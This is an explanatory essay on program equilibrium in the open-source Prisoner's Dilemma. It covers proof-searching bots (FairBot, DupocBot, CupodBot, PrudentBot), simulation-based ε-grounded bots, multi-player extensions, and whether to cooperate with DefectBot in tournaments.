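The time needed to search for a proof is a more serious difficulty. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰ texts of length 100, and real proofs are much longer than that. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the texts. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. That is plausible when programmers expect their programs to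 meet similar ones, but it partly brings back CliqueBot's problem, since a search that is good at finding proofs about one style of code may be poor with another.

### CupodBot

CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", swaps the two moves in DupocBot's code. It looks for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates.

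Critch and colleagues show that CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects too. But it can be exploited itself. When its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot and scores 0, because ten characters aren't enough to prove anything about DefectBot. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

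Two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and many readers expect it to cooperate more easily than DupocBot. The reasoning is the same as for two DupocBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there were a short proof that both CupodBots defect, they would find it and defect. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that they do defect. They therefore score 1 each, compared with 2 each for two DupocBots.

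Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they then become more transparent to each other, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. Organisations that expect to become more transparent should therefore first adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. The analogy is loose, since organisations don't search through proofs, but it shows a risk of transparency that most people would probably overlook.

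### When DupocBot meets CupodBot

The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot remained an open question for several years. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They had reason to expect opposite moves, because each program is the other with the two moves swapped. But swapping the moves in the programs does not swap them in the proof system that the programs use. As far as anyone knew, that system might have allowed shorter proofs about cooperation than about defection, which would have broken the symmetry.

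In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in a preprint with machine-checked proofs. The earlier paper had left the proof system open, and they built one in which the symmetry is exact. It consists of PA plus two symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that makes one of them stand for 0 and the other for 1 without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

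"Transposition" here means swapping the two moves. Swapping their symbols throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the rules of logic and the axioms of PA don't mention the moves, and the extra axiom comes in both orders. So whenever a program finds a proof within its limit, the transposed program finds the transposed proof within the same limit. Therefore, if both programs in a match are transposed, each program's move changes to the opposite one.

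Transposing both programs in the match between DupocBot and CupodBot turns each into the other, so the match is the same with the players listed in the other order. But transposing also reverses every move, so one program must cooperate and the other must defect. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. It scores 3 and CupodBot scores 0, whatever the limit k.

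DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can find a proof within its limit. CupodBot cooperates because its search fails, but DupocBot has no short proof of that failure, so it defects.

The calculation by levels gives the same answer for unlimited searches. At level 0 everything counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From level 1 onwards, FairBot defects because CupodBot defected at level 0, and CupodBot cooperates because FairBot cooperated at level 0.

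### What the machine checked

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose core program checks every step. The work runs to about 159,000 lines and took around two months. The authors designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest. It doesn't matter much who wrote a proof if a separate program has verified it. Readers still have to check that the definitions are right, and the authors list ten that all their results depend on. Readers also have to trust the library of formal logic that the work builds on.

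This kind of argument is worth checking by machine, since even specialists get the outcomes wrong. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against CooperateBot, and gave the answer as mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects, and that with a large enough limit it defects against every opponent. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that this program defects can be extended in a line or two to prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Finding that extended proof makes the program defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

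### What remains undecided

DupocBot can't always tell when another program's search fails, which leaves the outcomes of some matches open. In principle, one could prove the failure by checking every text of up to k characters, since there are only finitely many, and showing that none is the proof in question. But writing this out could take far more than k characters, so a program with limit k would never find it.

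Sometimes a proof search fails, but no proof of that failure can fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for a proof that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof would have proved something false. So it finds no proof and defects, even though no proof within the limit can show that it does.

In other cases the answer depends on an open question in logic. For any number n, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of the shortest such proof grows at least as fast as some small power of n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether roughly n symbols are enough.

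Critch and colleagues had asked whether a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one, but how it behaves towards DupocBot and its own copies depends on the open question. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which is true only because DupocBot's search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this proof. A limited one could only be given a higher limit, and this version uses the same limit for both conditions. If the limited PrudentBot finds the proofs it needs, it cooperates with DupocBot and its own copies. If it doesn't, all of these matches end in mutual defection. PrudentBot is therefore certain to earn 2 against FairBot and itself only when searches are unlimited.

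The preprint's main table covers twelve other programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy, and the preprint settles 69 of them. For the other nine, it proves what happens under each answer to the question about proof lengths. Its experiments with populations of programs assume that the short proofs don't exist, and a repeat of the runs assumes that they do.

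## Bots that cooperate by simulating each other

A program that simulates its opponent and plays the same move never finishes when its opponent is a copy of itself. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that a small change fixes this without a search for proofs. The modified program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability that the designer chooses, such as 0.05.

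```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent's code):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return the opponent's move against this program
```

To carry out the last line, the program runs the opponent's code with its own code as the input.

### Why the simulations end

When two of these bots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. But each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running its opponent, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n programs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 programs and 0.6% for 100. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

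The chain contains L programs on average, counting the one that plays the actual match. That program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same average length, so L = 1 + (1 − ε)L. This gives L = 1/ε, or 20 programs when ε is 0.05.

Two of these bots always cooperate with each other. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the program it ran. If the bot were instead designed to defect with probability ε, two copies would always defect for the same reason. Copying alone allows either outcome, so the last program's move determines which one occurs.

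Only one of the two programs needs the random step. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld allows ε to be zero for one player, whose program is then the plain copying program. The chain of simulations still ends, because every other program in it may cooperate immediately.

### What DefectBot earns

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player's average score is 1, plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. When ε is 0.05, the grounded bot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot earns 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.10 and the grounded bot earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

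| ε | Average chain between two grounded bots | Grounded bot's score against DefectBot | DefectBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 programs | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 20 programs | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 10 programs | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 2 programs | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Suppose one player has submitted the grounded bot and the other is considering a program that cooperates with it with probability c. The grounded bot will cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the other player will score

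1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

When ε is 0.05, this is 1.10 + 0.90c, which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is 1. Two grounded bots are therefore a program equilibrium, and this holds for any ε up to one half. Above one half, DefectBot would earn more than 2. The limit depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in the 2022 note, which uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

A program can't be designed to cooperate when the grounded bot simulates it and defect in the actual match, because it receives the same input both times.

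### Cooperation as the price of halting

The grounded bot is exploitable in the sense of Barasz and colleagues, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and gets nothing in return. The designer accepts this loss because the random step makes the chain of simulations end. Halving ε halves the loss but doubles the chain's average length.

Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If a repeated game has a 5% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 20 rounds on average. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an average total of 19, while the defector's average total is 22. Dividing by 20 gives 0.95 and 1.10, which exactly match the expected scores when the bot plays DefectBot. In both settings, the loss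 comes from having to move once before there is anything to copy.

A designer could add a check for DefectBot's code before the random step. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests a similar check for CooperateBot, against which the grounded bot scores 2 when it could score 3. He calls such additions unsatisfying because they handle only particular kinds of program.

Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. An opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 point if the opponent chose CooperateBot, but loses 2 points if the opponent chose the second program. Exploitation therefore raises the expected score only if CooperateBot is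 more than twice as likely as the second program. Oesterheld would worry about this with an opponent who knew the research, but he expects most CooperateBots in a real tournament to come from people who hadn't thought much about the game.

### Simulating bots and proof-searching bots

Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the grounded bot and FairBot cooperate with each other, even though they use different methods. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded bot" and G be "the grounded bot cooperates with FairBot". As before, □G means that PA proves G.

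1. □G → F. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. F → G. The grounded bot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. □G → G. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. G. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

PA therefore proves that the grounded bot cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the grounded bot does the same.

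The proof has to cover a program that makes random choices, so Oesterheld treats the grounded bot as an ordinary program with an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/16, for example, the bot cooperates at once when the first four bits are all 0. The proof in PA then needs only two cases, one where those bits are all 0 and one where they aren't.

The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists for the grounded bot, which cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot then scores 1.10 and the grounded bot 0.95, the same as when the grounded bot plays DefectBot. Cooperating 5% of the time lowers the grounded bot's score against DefectBot by only 0.05 points, but it also prevents mutual cooperation with PrudentBot, which would have earned the grounded bot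 1.05 points more.

To fix this, Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the grounded bot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with a grounded bot whose ε is 0.05, but defects against one whose ε is 0.06. Designers therefore still need some idea of which values others will choose.

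With that change, any two of FairBot, PrudentBot and the grounded bot cooperate, and each pair is a program equilibrium. This matters most when designers can't talk to each other beforehand, because they don't have to agree on the method, whereas with CliqueBot they would have to agree on every character of the code. The note sets aside limits on proof length, which matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot.

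### Why a third player makes simulations multiply

In a single game with three players, the natural extension of the grounded bot would run both of the other programs and cooperate if both cooperate. Cooper and colleagues show that this fails because the simulations multiply. With ε at 0.05, each program starts an average of 1.9 simulations, so there are on average about 3.6 at the second level and over 600 at the tenth. A round-robin tournament doesn't raise this problem, because each match has only two players.

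Let h be the probability that all the simulations a program starts eventually end. The program cooperates at once with probability ε, and otherwise both of the simulations it starts must end, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below one half, the solution that applies is h = ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.05, the program has about a 5% chance of ever making a move.

Bots in a game with more than two players can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating only one other player each. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points instead. Each bot cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs one of the other two programs at random and copies its move. If one player switches to a program that defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 −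 ε)/(1 + ε), because it may copy that program directly or copy a bot that has copied it. With ε at 0.05, this probability is about 0.9q, so the player who switched gains q from defecting and loses about 1.8q from the others' defections. Cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third.

That works because defecting punishes everybody, so no bot has to identify who defected first. In another of their examples, player 1 has to identify the first defector. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 points to all three players or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1's move doesn't affect its own score, but it can transfer 3 points from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting and loses only 3 if player 3 defects in response, so player 1 has to take away another 3 to make defecting unprofitable. But if player 1's program simulates only player 2's and the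 result is "defect", that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3. Player 1's program would have to simulate both of the others, and then the number of simulations multiplies.

### What shared random numbers change

The simulations multiply out of control because each one makes its own random choice about whether to stop. Cooper and colleagues make them all stop at the same point. In their first version, every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε and moves at once if that number is at the top of the list. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the top.

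Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.71, 0.32, 0.03. Each program runs all the programs on the list beginning 0.32 and on the list beginning 0.03. The programs given the list beginning 0.32 also run all the programs on the list beginning 0.03. Every program given that last list chooses its move immediately. No simulation can go deeper than the first number below ε, however many simulations there are.

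The number of simulations can still grow exponentially with depth. If the programs run every one, their average running time is infinite for small ε, even though they always finish. But most of the simulations are repeats. With three players, there are only three different programs to run on each shortened list. If the programs store each result and reuse it, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

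The simulations now amount to a repeated game in which each shorter list is an earlier round. A program can respond to the whole history of that game, including its own earlier moves, whereas the original grounded bot responds to a single move by its opponent. This lets simulation sustain almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but each player must get strictly more than the guaranteed minimum.

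The method brings back some need for coordination. In the AXRP interview, Filan points out that designers would have to agree on which of the world's many public sources of random numbers to use, and how. Oesterheld accepts that the original bot doesn't have this drawback. If the designers choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, but the simulations no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had already coordinated when simulations stop, using a shared device that could detect how deep each simulation was.

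### Without shared random numbers

If there is no shared list, each program can draw its own and pass it to the programs it simulates. The simulations still end, but two programs may predict different moves for a third, and both predictions may differ from the move the third makes in the real game.

Cooper and colleagues show the consequences with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A defector gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but two can enforce a split that gives every pirate 9.

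Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs each detect this in simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other. They therefore both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, which leaves the first pirate with an average of at least 10.75. If they defect in response instead, she still averages about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that work only by simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating, although programs that compare texts, as Tennenholtz's do, can.

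The difficulty disappears if each player's score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. Then the punishers don't have to act together, because each punishment does the same damage whether or not the other occurs. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 has this property. So does the example in which player 1 moves points between the other two. In that example, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below one sixth.

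Running more than one simulation can also help when there are only two players. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 sends the money only if the program returns $4 in a simulation. Player 2 then earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. At q = 1/4 that is $2.25, more than the $2 it would earn by always returning $4. If player 1 requires two simulations in which the program returns $4, player 2 earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than $2. Player 1 can safely run two simulations here because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate player 1's. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers is still an open question.

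### Simulation compared with proof

Simulation is much easier to program than proof search. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the grounded bot in a few lines of Python, and describes proving what an arbitrary program will do as very challenging. According to the post, the drawback of simulation is that it can take a long time to run. Two grounded bots with ε = 0.01 go through an average of 100 programs to return "cooperate", whereas the length of FairBot's proof does not depend on ε. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise such a chain of simulations and skip it. That would help with familiar opponents, but simulating a slow program would still take a long time.

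The methods also differ in what designers must reveal. A proof search needs source code that it can analyse. Simulation needs only a way to run the opponent on a chosen input, so it could work with a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can prove much about. The opponent's designer could even keep the code secret and let others run it. But to exploit CooperateBot, a bot needs to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the bot defected, and running the opponent doesn't directly show this. A simulator can test the opponent against DefectBot, but the opponent may treat DefectBot differently from a simulator that defects.

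Scores differ most when the opponent moves at random. The table shows scores against programs that ignore their opponent's code and cooperate with a fixed probability. The grounded bot's ε is 0.05.

| Opponent cooperates | Grounded bot's score | Opponent's score against it | FairBot's score | Opponent's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% of the time | 1.48 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
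| 95% of the time | 1.95 | 1.96 | 2.90 | 0.05 |
| Always | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

FairBot defects against the program that cooperates 95% of the time, because it can't prove that the program cooperates. FairBot gains from this, since the opponent usually cooperates anyway. But if the opponent was meant to always cooperate and defects once in twenty matches because of an error, its designer would lose almost 2 points per match to that error against FairBot, and less than 0.05 against the grounded bot. If two designers both want to cooperate and one of their programs sometimes makes mistakes, simulation preserves most of the benefit of cooperation. A FairBot that accepted a proof of probable cooperation could also cooperate with such a program, but its designer would have to decide in advance how much defection to tolerate.

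## Cooperating with a known DefectBot in a many-player tournament

The ε-grounded FairBot's random step sometimes makes it cooperate with DefectBot. A player could also read DefectBot's code, know that it will defect, and cooperate on purpose. In that match, cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 point, raises DefectBot's by 2, and can't change DefectBot's move.

Cooperating with DefectBot can therefore only help the player through its other matches. In a round-robin tournament, the other entries can read the player's code and work out how it treats DefectBot. Some may cooperate with the player because of what they find, and others may defect.

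### Counting the rewards and penalties

TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, whereas PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot.

In an invented example, a tournament contains d DefectBots, t TrollBots and p PrudentBots, and a designer is choosing between two programs to add. StrictBot defects against DefectBot and TrollBot, and cooperates with PrudentBot. LenientBot cooperates with DefectBot, and defects against TrollBot and PrudentBot. StrictBot and LenientBot are both simple enough for the other programs to prove how they behave.

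| Score against each | StrictBot | LenientBot |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 0 |
| TrollBot | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 |

LenientBot gets 3 points from TrollBot because TrollBot's rule asks only about DefectBot, which leaves LenientBot free to defect against TrollBot itself. Against PrudentBot, it ends up in mutual defection where StrictBot gets mutual cooperation. Over the whole tournament, LenientBot's score exceeds StrictBot's by

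2t − d − p

With one DefectBot and three TrollBots, the difference is 5 − p. LenientBot scores higher with four PrudentBots, 13 points to 12, and lower with six, 15 to 16.

TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot does poorly here because it gives DefectBot a small payoff and loses the cooperation of the original PrudentBot, without gaining TrollBot's cooperation.

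LenientBot's loss against PrudentBot comes from a crude test. PrudentBot treats cooperation with DefectBot as a sign that the opponent would cooperate with anyone, but LenientBot cooperates with DefectBot for a strategic reason. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld calls the test "hacky" because it doesn't directly check whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. He and Filan discuss a bot that would look for a proof of this, but Oesterheld suspects that two copies of it would each have trouble proving what the other's search fails to find. Solving that problem could shrink or eliminate the penalty p.

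The forum post *reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage* probably comes closest to a direct argument for cooperating with DefectBot. It describes TrollBot as DefectBot's patron, which spends its own points to get DefectBot better treatment, much as governments subsidise solar panels or low-emission cars. PrudentBot and TrollBot are then rival bidders in an auction over how the player treats DefectBot. In the example above, each TrollBot bids 2 points for cooperation and each PrudentBot bids 1 point for defection, while cooperating costs 1 point per DefectBot. On this view, a player should cooperate with DefectBot only when the bids for cooperation are high enough, because it has no general reason to be kind to DefectBot. The post adds that a player should often ignore such bids if the action is unsafe or morally forbidden.

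### When only first place counts

The formula leaves out DefectBot's own gain of 2 points, which matters if the designer wants to win the tournament rather than just score as many points as possible.

Another hypothetical tournament has one DefectBot, one TrollBot, three CooperateBots and the player. The player defects against the TrollBot and the CooperateBots and must decide only whether to cooperate with DefectBot.

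| Total score | If the player defects against DefectBot | If the player cooperates with DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 11 | 12 |
| DefectBot | 11 | 13 |
| TrollBot | 8 | 7 |
| Each CooperateBot | 6 | 6 |

Cooperating gains the player a point, as the formula predicts (2 − 1 − 0), but drops the player from a tie for first place to second place.

Prizes for rank give entrants a reason to lower their opponents' scores as well as raise their own, an incentive Oesterheld discusses in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He guesses that the effect is fairly small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, and it shrinks as the field grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. He also mentions an exception: a six-program field in which only two entries have a realistic chance of winning, and those two can recognise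 each other.

His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. DefectBot's extra 2 points could then never lower the player's rank, so the player could go back to comparing points. But each program would meet only about half as many opponents, so the ranking would be a less reliable guide to which programs are good.

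### No program is best against every opponent

The choice between StrictBot and LenientBot depends on the other entrants. The same is true of any choice of program, since somebody can always write an opponent that defects against that program alone. Such an opponent identifies the program by its text, but Barasz and colleagues found a similar obstacle among modal agents, which respond only to what they can prove about behaviour. If two modal agents ever make different moves against the same modal agent, then some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, treats programs that cooperate with DefectBot differently from programs that don't.

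A second obstacle involves no intention to reward or punish anybody. WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. WaitFairBot with number K cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

1. PA+K is consistent.
2. PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with this WaitFairBot.

PA+K is the Kth system in the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on. The first condition is true as far as anyone knows, so it doesn't stop WaitFairBot from cooperating. But to prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, another program needs a system strong enough to prove that condition.

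The level-by-level calculation, where "provable" means true at every lower level, shows what goes wrong. The first condition is false at levels 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects there whatever its opponent does. At any level n above K, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at every level from K to n − 1.

Suppose a modal agent's moves against DefectBot may vary at first, but it always defects from some level n onwards. If K is larger than n, the agent cannot yet distinguish WaitFairBot from DefectBot at level K, so it defects. WaitFairBot therefore defects at level K + 1, and it keeps defecting at later levels because it still takes the opponent's defection at level K into account. For example, FairBot always defects against DefectBot from level 1, so it fails to cooperate with any WaitFairBot whose K is 2 or more.

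Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot thus fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues state this result and outline its proof in a footnote. A stronger proof system only raises the K at which cooperation fails. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(K + 1) would cooperate with WaitFairBot for that K, but not for a higher one.

CooperateBot, by contrast, reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K. It scores 2, compared with 1 for an agent that gave up too early, but it scores 0 rather than 1 against DefectBot. If those were the only opponents, cooperating with DefectBot would give a higher total score whenever slow WaitFairBots outnumbered DefectBots. The theorem shows that an agent that defects against DefectBot loses points against some possible opponents, but not that it would lose many in any likely field.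 To justify cooperating with DefectBot, a designer would need some reason to expect opponents that are willing to cooperate but take that much logic to understand.

### Passing the test and defecting against the tester

LenientBot's 3 points from TrollBot illustrate a general weakness of third-party tests. Such a test checks how the opponent treats another bot, so an opponent can treat that bot well and the tester badly.

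JustBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat programs with the same behaviour alike. But a program that compares texts can cooperate with FairBot's text and defect against all others. When it plays FairBot, both cooperate and score 2. When it plays JustBot, it defects and scores 3, because JustBot cooperates after proving that the program cooperates with FairBot, without checking how the program treats JustBot itself.

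Text comparison can defeat the test in another way. TrollBot's code has to contain or describe one particular DefectBot, so a player could cooperate with exactly that text and defect against every DefectBot written differently. If no DefectBot in the tournament shares the text, the player gets TrollBot's cooperation without ever cooperating with a DefectBot in the tournament. If PrudentBot's code contains a different version, the player could defect against that version and get PrudentBot's cooperation too. The patronage post assumes that no player can get both bots to cooperate this way, which is right for modal agents but not for programs that read text.

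TrollBot's designer could protect it by adding PrudentBot's first condition, so that it cooperates only if it proves that the opponent cooperates both with it and with DefectBot. In the invented field from earlier, LenientBot would have to cooperate with this safer TrollBot and would score 2 against it instead of 3. LenientBot's advantage over StrictBot would fall from 2t − d − p to t − d − p. With one DefectBot and three of the safer TrollBots, two PrudentBots would cancel the benefit of cooperating with DefectBot.

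### Sparing CooperateBot, or punishing it

A third-party test can use CooperateBot instead of DefectBot. In 2013, before the deadline for a tournament of code-reading programs on the forum LessWrong, an entrant announced that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot. They advised others to prepare their entries accordingly but did not publish the code.

Another forum user joked that one should defect against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. There is some reason to punish it, since each CooperateBot gives DefectBot 3 points where a defector would give it 1. But defecting against CooperateBot doesn't take those points back, and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot whatever anyone else does. The punishment can work only on designers who expect it and submit a different bot.

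Participants also found a bot that could exploit the announced program. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so this bot cooperates with CooperateBot and passes the announced program's test. But the announced program defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The bot therefore defects against the announced program and scores 3 while the announced program scores 0.

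The announcement was a bluff. The entrant had submitted a program that defected only against programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who had followed the advice would have given up a point against each CooperateBot, and the entrant's program would have defected against them for it. This is a good reason to discount promises of patronage from designers who keep their code secret.

The forum discussion *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive* contains a more serious case for the same kind of test. Its proposed rule is to defect against bots that defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with all others. A bot that follows this rule reaches mutual cooperation with copies of itself and with FairBot, since they all cooperate with CooperateBot, and it defects against DefectBot. In each match it only has to predict how its opponent would play against CooperateBot, a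 very simple program, so it avoids infinite regress and needs little computation. The proposer argues that CooperateBots would be rare in an evolving population because so many programs exploit them, so a bot would give up few points by cooperating with them. The proposer also argues that few programs would cooperate with CooperateBot but defect against a bot that follows this rule.

Another participant objected that the rule defects against players who follow more advanced decision theories, since these exploit CooperateBot. For the same reason, it defects against PrudentBot, which would otherwise cooperate. Whenever a program that punishes exploiters of CooperateBot meets one that exploits it, each scores one point less than if both had cooperated. The rule takes little compute to run, but how many points a player loses by adopting it depends on how many PrudentBots are in the tournament.

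A program could go further and punish programs that fail to punish. Suppose another invented field has one DefectBot, one CooperateBot, four FairBots and four PrudentBots. Without this extra punishment, each PrudentBot scores 18, each FairBot 17 and DefectBot 11. The FairBots cooperate with CooperateBot, even though it cooperates with DefectBot. If the PrudentBots defected against the FairBots for cooperating with CooperateBot, and the FairBots defected in return, each PrudentBot would fall to 14 and each FairBot to 13, while DefectBot would still get 11. Such a threat can help only if designers hear about it in time and change their programs.

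### When the match may be a simulation

A program playing DefectBot can't tell whether the match is real, because another entry might be simulating the match to see what the program does. In a simulation, the point lost by cooperating with DefectBot doesn't count, but the program's move may determine how the other entry plays in a real match.

Oesterheld's series of programs works this way, with each program rewarding cooperation with the one before it. In the interview, he says a player facing the CooperateBot at the bottom of the series might be in a simulation run by a program higher up.

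The same construction works with DefectBot at the bottom, though it then looks more like extortion. Suppose the opponent submits DefectBot with probability 10%, the second program with probability 9%, the third with 8.1%, and so on, with each probability nine tenths of the last. By cooperating with DefectBot, the player loses 1 point 10% of the time and gains 2 points 9% of the time, which raises the player's expected score. The same holds at every later step. A player who always cooperates expects 1.8 points, and the opponent then expects 2.1. A player who always defects expects 1. Cooperating with DefectBot is the player's best response here, but it also rewards the opponent for including DefectBot.

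Filan raised the more basic problem that most things in the world, such as water bottles, aren't agents, and someone who treated every object as a possible test would behave very strangely. Oesterheld replied that the player has to judge how likely it is that someone is simulating what it does against that object and acting on the result. Nobody has much reason to do that with a water bottle. In an ordinary tournament, he guessed that about 30% of entries don't work properly and that very few belong to an elaborate scheme.

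His reply concerned CooperateBot, but the case for cooperating with DefectBot is even weaker. DefectBot is an obvious program to submit for someone who believes defection is always right or who lacks time, so its presence is weak evidence that anyone is running tests. The possibility of a simulation also doesn't by itself favour cooperation, because the tester running it might work like PrudentBot and defect against a player that cooperated with DefectBot. To justify cooperating, the player has to think that testers who reward it are common enough, which again means comparing 2t with d + p.

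### Players who reason alike

Rapoport argued that similar reasoners will reach the same decision and so should both cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this argument "superrationality" and thought the players only needed to know that they had similar mental abilities. Barasz and colleagues call that claim controversial, but regard cooperation between FairBots as a formal version of the idea, in which the bots read each other's code instead of assuming they are similar.

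Superrationality gives no reason to cooperate with DefectBot, because DefectBot doesn't reason and defects whatever the player decides. A participant in the forum discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* says that even decision theories designed to cooperate with themselves needn't cooperate with some players, such as DefectBot. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* similarly says that evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal for cooperating with distant agents one can never meet, covers only agents whose decisions are linked to one's own.

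In a subtler version, the similar reasoners are the other entrants. Suppose 19 of them think alike and will all adopt the same policy towards a single DefectBot, while cooperating with one another. If they all cooperate with DefectBot, each scores one point less than if they had all defected against it. Their choice affects only their own scores and DefectBot's, so superrational players should agree to defect against it.

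They would agree to cooperate only if they valued DefectBot's points more than half as much as their own. But someone who cared that much about every opponent would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Winning over observers

One argument for kindness to people who will never return it is that others are watching. The usual historical example is the early Christians, who nursed pagans as well as one another during epidemics. The fourth-century emperor Julian, who opposed them, complained that they supported the pagan poor as well as their own. This may have attracted converts, both by showing outsiders that the community was generous and by selecting unusually committed members.

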